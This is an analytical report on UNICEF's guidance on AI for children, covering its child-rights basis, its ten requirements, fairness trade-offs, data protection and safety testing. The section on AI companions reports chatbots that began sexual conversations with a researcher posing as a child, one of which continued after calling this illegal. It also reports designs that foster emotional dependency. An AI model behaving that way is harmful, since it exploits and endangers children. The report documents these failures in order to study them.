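# UNICEF's Guidance on AI for Children: Its Basis in Child Rights, Its Requirements and Its Recommendations

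## What the guidance is and the child rights it rests on

UNICEF, the United Nations Children's Fund, publishes guidance for governments and companies on making artificial intelligence (AI) policies and systems that respect the rights of everyone under 18. It has issued three versions: a draft in September 2020, version 2.0 in November 2021 and version 3.0, the current text, in December 2025. Each version is built around a short list of what UNICEF calls requirements (nine in 2021, ten now), with several recommendations under each. UNICEF calls AI that meets the requirements "child-centred", meaning that it protects children, provides for them fairly and lets them take part. The guidance is not binding, but it is based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child (the Convention), a 1989 UN treaty that states must obey if they have ratified it.

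For the draft, UNICEF adopted the definition of AI used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines AI as machine-based systems that, given objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This is broad enough to cover both a talking toy and software that helps decide a family's application for housing.

### Who wrote it, for whom and why

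Four people wrote the draft, UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020): Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden; Klara Pigmans of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI; and Steven Vosloo and Melanie Penagos of UNICEF. UNICEF's internal think-tank ran the project, with funding and technical support from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The partnership with Finland was part of the project's early phase, from 2019 to 2021, according to the project's page, UNICEF's *AI for children*. A Finnish official still sits on UNICEF's expert advisory group, along with academics and a policy director from Microsoft.

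The draft is for public officials who write or carry out AI policy at any level, and for businesses, from the executives who write codes of conduct to the teams who build the products. UNICEF's version 3.0 (2025) explicitly adds legislators and businesses that only buy AI systems, so a firm that licenses a chatbot can no longer treat children's rights as only its supplier's responsibility.

By 2020, more than 60 countries had released AI initiatives, mostly about growth and competitiveness, and governments, companies and advocacy groups had produced over 160 sets of AI principles. UNICEF did not want to add another set, but it objected that the existing ones hardly mentioned children. As evidence, it cited a review of 19 national AI strategies, whose engagement with children's issues the draft guidance called "immature". *What do national AI strategies say about children?* (Penagos, 2020)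 gives the number as 20 and describes the review in more detail. The reviewers looked for four things: better services for children, protection of their data, teaching them about AI and preparing them as a workforce. One strategy had nothing meaningful on any of these, and barely a handful spent more than 1,000 words on them. Strategies that mentioned children usually discussed schooling or future jobs, while protection from discrimination, abuse and exploitation was mostly missing.

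This is decent evidence that the people writing AI policy were not thinking much about children, but weaker evidence of anything else. The strategies differed so much in length and maturity that UNICEF's *National AI strategies and children* (2020) does not try to compare countries, and a state may well protect children through its privacy or education law without mentioning this in its AI strategy. Five years later, in version 3.0 of the guidance, UNICEF judged that serious efforts remain the exception.

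The draft drew on five regional workshops with over 200 participants from 39 countries, a survey with 33 further responses (some from countries that seldom feature in AI debates, such as Cameroon, Jamaica and Nepal), and separate workshops with children. UNICEF then opened the text to public comment and received 50 submissions, according to UNICEF's *Growing up in an AI world* (2021), while eight organisations tried it out in their own work. UNICEF's *AI policy guidance* (2021) describes the comments as "overwhelmingly positive", though people who volunteer to comment on a children's charter probably already supported its aims. The more informative comments asked for more for parents and teachers, and for explicit recommendations on very young children, children with disabilities and victims of violence. Some respondents wanted children to share in decisions as well as be heard.

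Version 2.0 incorporated these comments. UNICEF launched it at an online conference on 30 November and 1 December 2021, described in its *Global Forum on AI for Children* (2021). ChatGPT was released a year later. According to UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, generative AI, children's growing use of it and new AI laws prompted the third version. UNICEF drew on its advisory group, a consultation with civil society, governments and academics, peer review, and new research that included a study of children and caregivers in twelve countries. The main additions concern AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant), sexual abuse images made with AI, child labour in the AI supply chain, environmental harm and the use of AI in armed conflict.

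### What the Convention requires, and of whom

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on 20 November 1989, and it entered into force in September 1990. UNICEF's *Convention on the Rights of the Child* page calls it the most widely ratified human rights treaty in history. The Convention binds states. Companies cannot join it, and any duties they have under it come through national law. Article 4, in UNICEF's *Convention on the Rights of the Child text* (1989), requires each state to take "all appropriate" legislative, administrative and other measures to implement the rights. For economic, social and cultural rights, each state must do so to the maximum extent of its available resources.

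Enforcement is mild. A state reports to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, a body of eighteen independent experts, within two years of joining and every five years after that. The Committee can respond with suggestions and general recommendations. Under Article 45, UNICEF may attend when the Committee considers matters within UNICEF's mandate, and the Committee may invite its expert advice. UNICEF's views on children's rights therefore have some standing, but they are not legally binding.

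The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child uses four of the Convention's articles to interpret all the others. Its *General comment No. 25* (2021) explains how the Convention applies to the digital environment, including what those four articles mean online.

- **Non-discrimination (article 2).** Every child in a state's jurisdiction has the same rights, whatever the race, sex, language, disability or other status of the child or the parents. The Committee counts automated profiling and decisions that rest on biased, partial or unfairly obtained data as possible sources of discrimination.
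- **Best interests of the child (article 3).** In all actions concerning children, their best interests must be "a primary consideration".
- **Life, survival and development (article 6).** States must secure these "to the maximum extent possible". Online, the Committee includes protection from sexual exploitation and from content that promotes suicide.
- **Respect for the child's views (article 12).** A child who can form a view may express it in all matters affecting him or her, and adults must give it due weight according to the child's age and maturity. For the Committee that extends to the design of digital products.

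Article 3 of the treaty makes the child's best interests "*a* primary consideration", while article 21, on adoption, makes them "*the* paramount consideration". In most decisions, therefore, a child's interests must weigh heavily but can, in principle, give way to something else. Article 3 lists who must apply the rule, naming public and private social welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures, but not ordinary companies. UNICEF's draft paraphrases the rule as "public and private stakeholders should always act in the best interests of the child", which is both broader and stronger than the treaty. That is fine as advice, but a company that wanted to dispute a legal duty would start by pointing to this difference.

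Several more specific articles are also relevant to AI. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, and a toy that records a child's conversations may well violate it. Articles 13 and 17 cover the freedom to seek and share information and access to diverse sources, both of which an algorithm can affect when it chooses what a child sees next. Articles 28 and 29 concern education, which should aim to develop the child's personality, talents and abilities to their fullest potential. Article 31 gives children a right to rest and play. Article 32 protects them from economic exploitation and harmful work, article 34 from sexual exploitation, and article 36 from all other forms of exploitation.

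None of these articles mentions computers, which is why general comment No. 25 matters so much to the guidance. The Committee published it in March 2021, between the draft and version 2.0, after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. The Committee names artificial intelligence as part of the digital environment and holds that digital technology affects children's rights even when they never go online. It also says states should require companies to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments (structured checks of how a product or policy affects children's rights), and should outlaw the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes.

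A general comment is an interpretation by the treaty's expert body. States take it seriously, but they never ratified it. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that many of the comment's provisions are relevant to AI but that existing guidance still needs to be consolidated and expanded.

For companies, UNICEF also draws on the Children's Rights and Business Principles, which set out what every business should do to respect and support children's rights in the workplace, the marketplace, the community and the environment. Unlike the Convention, these principles are addressed directly to companies, but no treaty makes them binding.

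The guidance is not legally binding. In the draft, UNICEF wrote that it would "invite and challenge" governments and businesses to use it, and a notice at the front describes the statements as the authors' views and not necessarily UNICEF policy. A government does not breach a treaty merely by ignoring the recommendations, but it may well breach article 16 if it lets schools scan pupils' faces without any legal basis.

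### Protection, provision and participation

In the draft, UNICEF sorts children's rights into three groups and gives each a motto. Protection, or "do no harm", covers the rights to be free from discrimination, abuse and exploitation, and the right to privacy, including the protection of personal data. It also covers access to a remedy, meaning a formal way to complain when someone has violated a right. Provision, or "do good", covers the rights to health care, education, information, rest, leisure and play, on terms that give every child a fair chance. UNICEF adds that AI should serve these ends only when it is appropriate to use AI at all. Participation, or "include all children", rests on the right to express views and have adults weigh them. It means that children should help to shape AI systems and should understand enough to make informed choices about using them.

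In the draft, UNICEF describes children as people with dignity, agency and entitlements of their own. It rejects the "traditional welfare approach", which makes children "passive objects of care and charity". Much child safety policy takes that approach: adults identify a danger, remove it and provide something wholesome in its place. Unlike someone who receives charity, someone who holds a right can demand an explanation, object and seek a remedy, and somebody else has a duty to respond. If a school's software wrongly labels a girl as likely to fail, a welfare approach would judge the adults by their intentions, while a rights approach entitles her to know about the label and contest it.

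The Convention allows for the fact that small children cannot do any of this. Its preamble speaks of the child's "physical and mental immaturity" and need for special safeguards, and article 5 leaves parents to guide children in a way that fits their "evolving capacities". Children hold their rights from the start, and as they grow, they take over more of the exercise of those rights from their parents.

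The same reasoning applies to the age of digital consent, at which a child can agree, without a parent, to an online service's use of personal data. In many countries this age is 13. UNICEF holds in the draft that a child who reaches it should not then count as an adult, because rights under the Convention last until 18. (Article 1 has an exception for countries where adulthood comes earlier by law.) Reaching the age of consent only allows the child to agree. A 14-year-old who has clicked "agree" still has a right to privacy and a right not to be exploited, and the Committee's call for a ban on commercial profiling covers children of any age.

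### When the requirements apply

All the draft's requirements and recommendations apply to any AI system that children interact with, that was designed for children, or that affects children.

A reading tutor for seven-year-olds meets all three criteria. A general chatbot designed for adults meets the first once children start using it, as they will. Software that scores a parent's welfare claim meets the third because it affects the child, even though no child uses it. The third criterion broadens the test the most. The second adds very little, since children will nearly always use a system designed for them, and it is probably most useful before launch, when a system has no users. Under this test, developers cannot exempt a product by saying it was never meant for children.

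Later versions also cover AI systems that are not designed for children. The 2021 recommendations, reproduced in UNICEF Switzerland and Liechtenstein's leaflet *Policy guidance on AI for children*, apply whenever AI systems "interact with or impact children", and version 3.0 covers any system that may affect them.

The test is too broad because it covers any system that affects children, however slightly. Even a program that times traffic lights affects them a little, so taken literally, every requirement applies to most consumer software and nearly all government software. UNICEF responds by separately recommending that the requirements be adapted to the national or local context. That is sensible, but it leaves each agency or company to work out how much effort a marginal case deserves.

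### When health and privacy collide

UNICEF acknowledges in the draft that upholding all children's rights at once "can demand striking a delicate balance". For example, a health system that uses AI in children's care needs to collect enough data about them and still protect their privacy and agency.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants software that suggests drug doses for children. The hospitals would need to train it on children's records, even though using adults' records would avoid any loss of children's privacy. Under the draft, adults' data should not determine children's treatment or medication, because this could expose children to unknown risks. Article 24 of the Convention, the right to the highest attainable standard of health, supports the same conclusion.

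Article 16 does not forbid this, since it prohibits only arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child has set out the conditions that interference must meet. The law must provide for it, and its purpose must be legitimate. It must also collect no more data than necessary, be proportionate, be designed around the child's best interests and stay within the Convention's aims. The hospitals can meet these conditions by recording age, weight, diagnosis, dose and outcome, and leaving out the child's school and the family's benefit payments. Keeping home addresses in case they prove useful would not meet them. In the draft, UNICEF adds the highest level of protection for the data, a child's ability to see, control and delete it in line with age and maturity, parental consent for younger children, and a review of consent as the child grows up.

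That settles a good deal. Refusing to collect anything is wrong, and so is collecting everything. Neither health nor privacy wins automatically.

The guidance does not specify how much data is "proportionate", and more records will usually make the software more accurate. UNICEF also recommends datasets that include a diversity of children, such as rural and minority children, but a child with a rare condition in a small village is easy to identify even without a name on the record. The children the software is most likely to fail if their data is left out therefore also face the most risk from supplying it. The principle of best interests does not resolve this either, because the child whose record trains the software bears the risk but may have recovered long before the software improves another child's dose.

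In the draft, UNICEF asks people to address such tensions "openly and collaboratively". It would be hard to do much better in a document meant for every country, since any fixed threshold would be wrong for most hospitals. The drawback is that two hospitals could reach opposite decisions and both cite the guidance.

### From nine requirements to ten

Eight of the nine requirements in the 2021 guidance have a counterpart by title in the 2025 version. The exception is requirement 7, on giving governments and businesses knowledge of AI and children's rights. In the 2025 version, the headings of requirement 1, on regulation and oversight, and requirement 6, on responsible practice, are new.

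They are less new in substance. Version 2.0 already recommended writing child rights into AI regulation and setting up oversight bodies, but it placed these recommendations under the sixth requirement, on transparency and accountability. Regulation now comes first, followed by safety and privacy, while children's development has moved from first place to seventh. UNICEF does not present the list as a ranking, but readers who look only at the first few requirements will get a different impression of the guidance in 2025 than in 2021.

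| Version 2.0 (2021) | Version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|
| 1. Support children's development and well-being | 7. Support children's best interests, development and well-being |
| 2. Ensure inclusion of and for children | 8. Ensure inclusion of and for children |
| 3. Prioritize fairness and non-discrimination for children | 4. Ensure non-discrimination and fairness for children |
| 4. Protect children's data and privacy | 3. Protect children's data and privacy |
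| 5. Ensure safety for children | 2. Ensure safety for children |
| 6. Provide transparency, explainability and accountability for children | 5. Provide transparency, explainability and accountability for children |
| 7. Empower governments and businesses with knowledge of AI and children's rights | No counterpart by title |
| 8. Prepare children for present and future developments in AI | 9. Prepare and skill children for present and future developments in AI |
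| 9. Create an enabling environment for child-centred AI | 10. Create an enabling environment for child-centred AI |
| No counterpart by title | 1. Ensure regulatory frameworks, oversight and compliance for child-centred AI |
| No counterpart by title | 6. Respect human and child rights through responsible AI practice |

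## Fairness, data protection and safety

Requirements 3, 4 and 5 of the 2021 guidance (version 2.0) contain eleven recommendations. UNICEF kept all eleven headings word for word from the 2020 draft, so the draft's explanations are a good guide to the 2021 recommendations.

### Fairness

Requirement 3 applies article 2 of the Convention, on non-discrimination, to AI. In the draft, UNICEF rules out discrimination on any basis, including age, ethnicity, disability, family income and whether a child lives in a town or the countryside. It also says AI policies should give priority to the most vulnerable children, among them girls, refugees, children with disabilities and children from minorities. An agency can therefore treat every child identically and still fall short. For example, a reading tutor that listens to pupils read aloud but understands only the national accent is nearly useless to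 some pupils with other accents, even though everyone gets the same product. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* makes a similar point about children who speak minority languages, and 5Rights Foundation's joint statement *AI and Children's Rights* (2026) argues that bias falls hardest on children whom society already excludes.

The other two recommendations are that developers collect data from a diverse range of children and check its accuracy and quality, and that they keep testing and adjusting the algorithm. For the reading tutor, that means recording children with many accents, comparing error rates across accents, and repeating the comparison after each update.

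This would catch many problems, but not all. In UN News' *Digital Child's Play* (2021), Jasmina Byrne, then UNICEF's policy chief, cited a real case of harm from the algorithm that set UK exam grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results, so a brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record could be marked down. Byrne treats this as a problem of biased data, but the regulator already had results from schools across the country. Adding more would not have helped, because the mistake was to judge pupils by the results of earlier pupils at the same school.

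Even with good data, developers have to decide what "fair" means. The draft says that no single technical definition is optimal and that developers need to consider the trade-offs between several. In an invented example of these trade-offs, which is not UNICEF's, a child-welfare agency uses a score to flag children who may be in danger at home. The score covers two groups of 1,000 children, and the danger is twice as common in group A as in group B.

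| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children at real risk | 200 | 100 |
| At-risk children the score finds | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Children flagged in total | 320 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms among children not at risk | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |

The score is fair by two standards, because it flags the same share of endangered children in each group and a flag is equally likely to be correct in each. But a safe child in group A is more than twice as likely to be visited by a social worker as a safe child in group B.

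The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group at risk, *s* the share of those children whom the score finds, and *q* the share of flags that are right. Correct flags then make up *s* × *p* of the group. Each correct flag comes with (1 − *q*)/*q* false ones, and all the false ones land on the 1 − *p* of children who are safe. So:

false-alarm rate = *s* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

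When *s* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, the false-alarm rate is 20% if *p* is 0.2 and 8.9% if *p* is 0.1. If two groups have the same *s* and *q* but different *p*, their false-alarm rates must also differ, unless the score produces no false alarms or correctly identifies no one.

The agency could make the score stricter in group A until the false alarm rate there fell to 8.9%, or about 71 children. If half the flags were still right, the score would find only 71 of the 200 children at risk, instead of 160. A stricter score would probably be right more often, and so miss fewer children at risk, but then a flag would be more likely to be right in group A than in group B. Loosening the score in group B until the rates matched would flag 100 more safe children.

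Figures for "real risk" usually come from past reports by teachers, neighbours and police. If these people report families in group A more readily, the figure of 200 partly reflects bias, and comparing error rates will not reveal that bias.

UNICEF's draft advice to developers, which also tells them to recognise that measures of fairness affect children differently, is correct but incomplete. Someone still has to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable for each endangered child found, and that seems a poor decision to leave to a software team. The agency should make it publicly and publish all three rates for each group.

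Leiden Law Blog's *Growing up with AI* criticises the draft guidance as vague, using this requirement as an example. It argues that the draft's caption, "AI must be for all children", differs from non-discrimination, which is about not excluding children. This is true of the caption, but the text under it plainly prohibits discrimination. Version 3.0 replaces "prioritize" in the requirement's title with the firmer "ensure". UNICEF's list of its main additions in 2025 includes nothing about choosing between measures of fairness.

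### Data and privacy

Requirement 4 is based on article 16, the right to privacy. In UNICEF's draft, children's data includes the content they create, the information others collect about them and what algorithms infer about them. For example, the reading tutor might infer from a boy's hesitations that he has dyslexia, although neither he nor his parents told the company this. Under the draft, that inference is his data, and he should be able to see it and have it deleted.

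Data collection should be proportionate, as with hospital records. The tutor needs a recording only until the reading is scored, and it does not need the boy's address. Privacy by design means that the company builds these choices into the product before launch, so that parents do not have to find the right settings. The draft also links privacy to other rights, including freedom of expression and protection from economic exploitation through profiling and marketing.

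Children's control over their data is harder to put into practice. The draft calls for services to revisit consent at "key developmental stages" but gives no ages. Suppose a mother consents to an AI tutor when her daughter is six, and at thirteen the girl refuses. The company can delete her recordings, but removing their influence from a model already trained on them may require retraining it. The draft does not say whether the girl can demand that, or when a parent's access should end. Such access matters a great deal to a fifteen-year-old who has asked a chatbot about being gay.

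The recommendation on groups is the most original of the four. Privacy law mostly protects individuals, but a company can learn that children in one district tend to read badly and sell that finding without naming anyone. A child can't prevent this by deleting a record. UNICEF asks for clear policies, procedures and responsibilities for such risks, but it is less clear who could object on a group's behalf.

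Requirement 4 also conflicts with requirement 3. To fill in a table like the one above, the agency must know which group each child belongs to, and the draft lists ethnicity among the particularly sensitive data that need special protection. The usual compromise is to store the group labels separately and let only the auditors use them. That works tolerably for a government agency, but a small app company may well decide that it is safest to collect no labels, and then it will never find out whether its product is biased.

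AI companions can fall far short of these requirements. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) discusses Samia Firmino's research on more than 100 companions, including an in-depth analysis of 11. The apps routinely collected photos, voice notes, location and health details, and information about sexual behaviour, though many were advertised as offering completely private chats. Some providers claimed that users consent to the use of their sensitive data by sharing it. Others admitted to training models on the data or using it to improve their advertising. The Mozilla Foundation ranked companions as the worst products it had ever reviewed for privacy.

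The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data protection think-tank, commented on the draft guidance in autumn 2020. Judging by its own summary, it asked for little about data. It wanted the guidance to reflect how childhood differs between countries, address the particular problems of marginalised children, and offer tools for applying the requirements. It also wanted more emphasis on children as active participants in developing AI, and on teaching them digital skills.

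UNICEF clearly met the request for tools. The draft came with a roadmap for policymakers and a planning canvas for software teams. In 2021 UNICEF added guides for parents and teenagers and published case studies of organisations that had tried the guidance, and version 3.0 has a checklist. UNICEF also addressed differences between countries by advising that the requirements be adapted to local context. There is weaker evidence that it acted on the requests about marginalised children and participation, since the relevant headings in version 2.0 are identical to the draft's, although version 3.0 gives more attention to accessibility for children with disabilities. Other respondents made much the same requests, so none of this can be attributed to FPF alone.

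### Assessing and testing for safety

Requirement 5 draws on the right to life, survival and development in article 6 and on the articles against abuse and exploitation. In the draft, UNICEF argues that children differ from adults biologically and psychologically and that they use apps in ways nobody anticipated. Developers therefore cannot assume that a system is safe for children because it has been safe for adults.

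The main tool is the child rights impact assessment. The draft calls for one even when a government is only considering buying a system. For a general chatbot, the company would first find out which children use it, including those who lie about their age. It would then go through their rights one by one, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, and decide what to change. Under the draft, the assessment should continue through planning, development and use, and cover effects on children's cognitive skills as well as immediate dangers. The company should therefore repeat the assessment for each new model. UNICEF published a toolbox for these assessments in 2025, with step-by-step guidance and a spreadsheet for businesses.

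Outsiders such as parents and regulators can rarely tell whether companies do any of this. None of the companies behind the companion apps in Firmino's review disclosed an assessment of their app's effects on children's rights or on data protection, though some may have done one privately. ITU's joint statement of November 2025 also calls for public assessments.

The draft also asks for thresholds of harm, and for the political will to halt a practice that harms children "even while the same AI systems may be beneficial to other groups". This is arguably the most demanding sentence in the three requirements. For example, a chatbot's long-term memory might help adults with dementia but make some thirteen-year-olds dependent on it. Article 3 could in principle allow the adults' interests to outweigh the children's, but the draft appears to say that they should not.

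The draft does not say whether the company must withdraw the feature from everyone or only from children. Withdrawing it only from children is better for adults, but the company must then know who is a child. At a July 2026 workshop for 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, participants described age checks as a prerequisite for many protections but also as a problem in themselves, because the methods rely on biometrics, credit cards or further data collection. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) records the discussion without naming speakers. The draft also sets no threshold for withdrawal, so a company that wants to keep a profitable feature can always say that the harm does not warrant withdrawing it.

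The draft also recommends constant testing for safety, security and robustness, including resistance to hacking, and suggests certification as one way to demonstrate the results. Six years later, some participants at the workshop said that companies still have too little incentive to test for child safety before launch. Testing costs money and delays the product, and a company that finds a danger may increase its legal risk. These participants suggested a credible label or certificate, similar to what UNICEF proposed in 2020.

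A certificate's value depends on the tests behind it, and most existing tests were made for adults. In UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (October 2026), Henrietta Ridley, UNICEF's head of AI, explains that children experience AI differently and that their needs vary with age, language, culture and circumstances. A chatbot might do well with a simulated English-speaking fifteen-year-old and badly with a real eight-year-old who types in Swahili, and an average score would hide the difference. Lily Caprani, who leads UNICEF's global advocacy, adds that evaluation should also ask whether children are "actually learning and flourishing". This is much harder to measure, because a tester can spot a sexual reply to a child in seconds but needs months and a comparison group to find out whether a tutor has improved anyone's reading.

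Little research exists that could supply such measures. UNICEF's research office, UNICEF Innocenti (2026), describes the evidence on AI and children as sparse and says adoption has far outpaced it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a charter on safer AI for children and pledged $2 million to a research network, partly for shared measurement tools, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. The money is welcome, but OpenAI is helping to fund tools that researchers will use to measure its own products.

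### AI companions

The draft defined AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Version 3.0 adds "content" to that list, and two of the main safety additions of 2025 concern systems that generate content.

AI companions can send messages unprompted, describe their emotions, remember personal details and accept virtual gifts that users pay for. When Firmino told the apps that she was a child, most of the responses raised serious safety concerns. Some bots began explicit sexual conversations at once, and one continued after stating that this was illegal. Only one had strong protections. It asked her age, adjusted its replies and urged her to report harmful behaviour. Many apps relied on users to state their own age, and several had no age check. Firmino also found that about 28% of the apps featured hyper-feminised characters for romance or sex, while about 1% featured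 male equivalents. She thinks this teaches boys and girls that women exist to please.

This was one researcher's study of a fast-changing market, and some of the apps have probably changed since. Still, the app that behaved well shows that the others could have done so too. The evidence on long-term effects is weaker. Firmino and Vosloo warn that constant validation may make children dependent and less able to cope with disagreement. Their warning is plausible, but it rests on psychologists' general knowledge of child development. UNICEF acknowledges in version 3.0 that little is known about AI's medium- and long-term effects on children.

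Five months before version 3.0 of the guidance appeared, UNICEF listed recommendations it planned to include. Chatbots should have thorough safety training and disclose that they are not human. They should detect and stop risky conversations and, when a child discloses a risk of harm, direct the child to support. General chatbots need these protections too, because they increasingly give personal and relationship advice, as Firmino and Vosloo note. UNICEF also wanted child safety laws to cover such systems, and it wanted a ban on AI that harms children by manipulating them.

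The weakest item on the list is that companies should never *intentionally* design a chatbot to create emotional dependency, because a company that trains its chatbot to keep people talking may create dependency without intending to. It would be better to judge the product by its effects or by features that anyone can inspect. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) takes the second approach and treats human-likeness as something designers can adjust to reduce risk. A chatbot that has no face, claims no feelings and never texts first is presumably easier to stop using, and an inspector can easily check for these features.

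UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) compares six jurisdictions as of May 2026 and concludes that few places have rules specific to chatbots, although more regulators now accept that companion-like systems pose distinct and heightened risks to children. UNICEF wants regulation to become preventive, with parents, teachers and businesses sharing the work. It makes separate recommendations for businesses that build the models and businesses that deploy them, and warns both not to treat these as a checklist for complying with national law.

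### Sexual abuse images and armed conflict

The safety requirement in the 2020 draft mentions child sexual abuse material only as something that AI could help to detect, but by 2025 AI was producing it. *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* (Buechner, 2026) reports a survey in 11 countries which found that images of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25. The true number could well be higher, because the figure depends on what children disclosed and a child may never learn that such an image exists.

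In response, UNICEF makes demands that it says reflect version 3.0 and that are more specific than most of the guidance. It calls on governments to extend the legal definition of abuse material to AI-generated content and to make it a crime to create, obtain, possess or distribute it. It calls on developers to build in safeguards against misuse, and on platforms to prevent the images from circulating, because platforms may now take days to remove an image after a victim reports it.

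Safeguards in the model are the least reliable of these measures. As Buechner notes, offenders can now run open-source models on ordinary home computers, where no company sees the request and a determined user can remove the safeguards. Protection therefore depends largely on criminal law and on detection by platforms. Detection can intrude on children's privacy, which article 16 protects, because a platform that scans every private message for abuse images also scans children's messages.

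UNICEF also lists AI in armed conflict and cyber operations among the 2025 additions. The draft's safety requirement dealt with attacks only as something an AI system should withstand. Article 38 of the Convention supports the wider scope, because it obliges states to respect the laws of war that protect children and to take all feasible measures to care for children affected by conflict. Software that picks out fighters from the air could mistake a tall fourteen-year-old for a man, and a cyberattack on a hospital's computers can shut down its neonatal ward. Impact assessments seem hard to carry out here, since armies rarely publish how their targeting systems perform and a ministry of defence is unlikely to invite outsiders to check.

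## Development, inclusion, education and access

In requirements 1, 2, 8 and 9 of version 2.0, UNICEF goes beyond preventing harm and asks that AI benefit children and that children help shape it. The recommendations again have the same headings as in the 2020 draft, where UNICEF explains them.

### Development and well-being

Under requirement 1, governments should work out how AI can benefit children and support those uses in their AI policies. Developers should base their designs on child rights, which in the draft could mean privacy, safety and inclusion "by design". For inclusion, the makers of a maths app might plan from the start for children who cannot tap small buttons. Developers should also use AI to improve children's well-being, which UNICEF defines broadly as being healthy and flourishing in mental, physical, social and environmental terms.

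In its draft, UNICEF wants developers to adopt "some measure of improved child well-being as a primary success criterion". Following this proposal would be a big change for companies, which usually judge an app by how many people use it, how long they use it and how much they pay. By UNICEF's standard, a homework app that doubled its users but made them sleep less would be a failure.

A developer could test this by taking a well-being questionnaire that psychologists already trust, giving the app to a random half of a group of volunteers, and comparing the halves some months later. The random split matters because lonely children may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, which would make the chatbot look harmful even if it did nothing. The test also needs a lot of children, since one app probably has a small effect on a whole life. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard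 deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

children. If *d* is 0.1, that is nearly 1,570 in each half. A large company can manage this, but most start-ups can't.

Even a good trial of this kind covers only months. Finding out how an AI tutor affects a six-year-old's thinking at sixteen would take ten years, and by then the company will have replaced the tutor many times. UNICEF admits in version 3.0 that little is known about AI's longer-term effects on learning and on cognitive and psychological development, which are most of what a well-being measure would need to include.

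The choice of questions also affects whether a product appears to improve well-being. 5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,128 children aged 10 to 17 in 49 countries. Of these children, 17% liked AI because it helps them feel supported or heard, but 42% thought it makes children spend less time with friends or family. An AI companion might score well on the first question and badly on the second, and a company that can choose its own measure will be tempted to choose the more flattering one. UNICEF now offers a toolbox, RITEC, for designing online games that support children's well-being, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot has helped children. For now, measuring well-being is probably more useful for detecting harm than for setting a goal. A company can check within weeks whether children are sleeping less or seeing less of their friends, and change the product if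 they are.

The environmental part of requirement 1 was short in the 2020 draft. UNICEF wrote that AI systems should not harm the physical environment, so that children can live in a sustainable world. No system literally meets that standard, because all of them use electricity and hardware. Environmental impacts are one of the main additions in version 3.0, and UNICEF says they particularly affect children, presumably in part because today's children will live with a damaged climate for longer than today's adults. In the *Me & AI* survey, 27% of children named harm to the environment among their main worries, more than the 22% who named being manipulated. This recommendation is in tension with requirement 9, under which many more children should have access to AI. Using the smallest model that does the job would reduce the tension but not remove it.

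### Inclusion, and what children said

In Requirement 2, UNICEF calls for diverse teams, inclusive design and children's participation. It reasons that diverse teams are less likely to build in bias and more likely to think of disadvantaged children. It says the people who collect data, regulate AI and oversee it should also be diverse, as well as "child-rights literate". Inclusive design means making products that work for children of every age, gender, ability and culture, and including parents, teachers, child psychologists and sometimes children in the design team.

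Article 12 of the Convention is the basis for children's participation, which UNICEF's draft strongly recommends for every system that the requirements cover. UNICEF reports that participants at the 2021 forum that launched version 2.0 said children's views should affect the product or policy, and cited Haru, a robot whose developers involved children in Japan, Uganda and Greece. Outsiders can test this by asking a company what it changed because of children.

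In version 3.0, UNICEF concedes that children "remain at the margin of shaping AI systems", especially in the Global South. Companies seem unsure how to involve them more. UNICEF reports that participants at its July 2026 workshop asked whether children should take part in testing at all, and whether caregivers or synthetic data could stand in for them. It is reasonable to keep children out of safety tests, since nobody should ask a twelve-year-old to provoke a chatbot into talking about sex. But synthetic data cannot satisfy article 12, because a simulated child has no views of its own.

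UNICEF consulted young people before writing the draft guidance. Its *Adolescent Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes nine workshops held between January and July 2020 in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, with 245 participants, most aged 14 to 16. Facilitators explained what AI is and then gave small groups a case to discuss, such as a health chatbot, facial recognition at a school gate or software that selects university applicants.

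The participants liked much about AI but did not want it to replace people entirely. They wanted a human involved in sensitive matters such as bullying or health. Many thought parents should teach children about the risks, since parents supply the devices, but some doubted that most parents know enough and worried that parents would invade their privacy. They thought AI systems collect too much data, though some accepted this as a reasonable trade-off. Participants in general worried about job losses, and those in Johannesburg worried most, which UNICEF links to South Africa's very high youth unemployment. In Chile and São Paulo, some objected that adults often consult adolescents but do not treat them as decision-makers.

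The consultation produced a useful list of concerns, but it can't show how common any of them is. UNICEF's partner organisations recruited the participants. Chile supplied 153 of the 245, all online because of the pandemic, while New York supplied nine. No participant was under 12, and the age range went up to 19, so a few may have been adults. The facilitators' introductions may also have shaped the answers, particularly in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, where some participants had never heard of AI. The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

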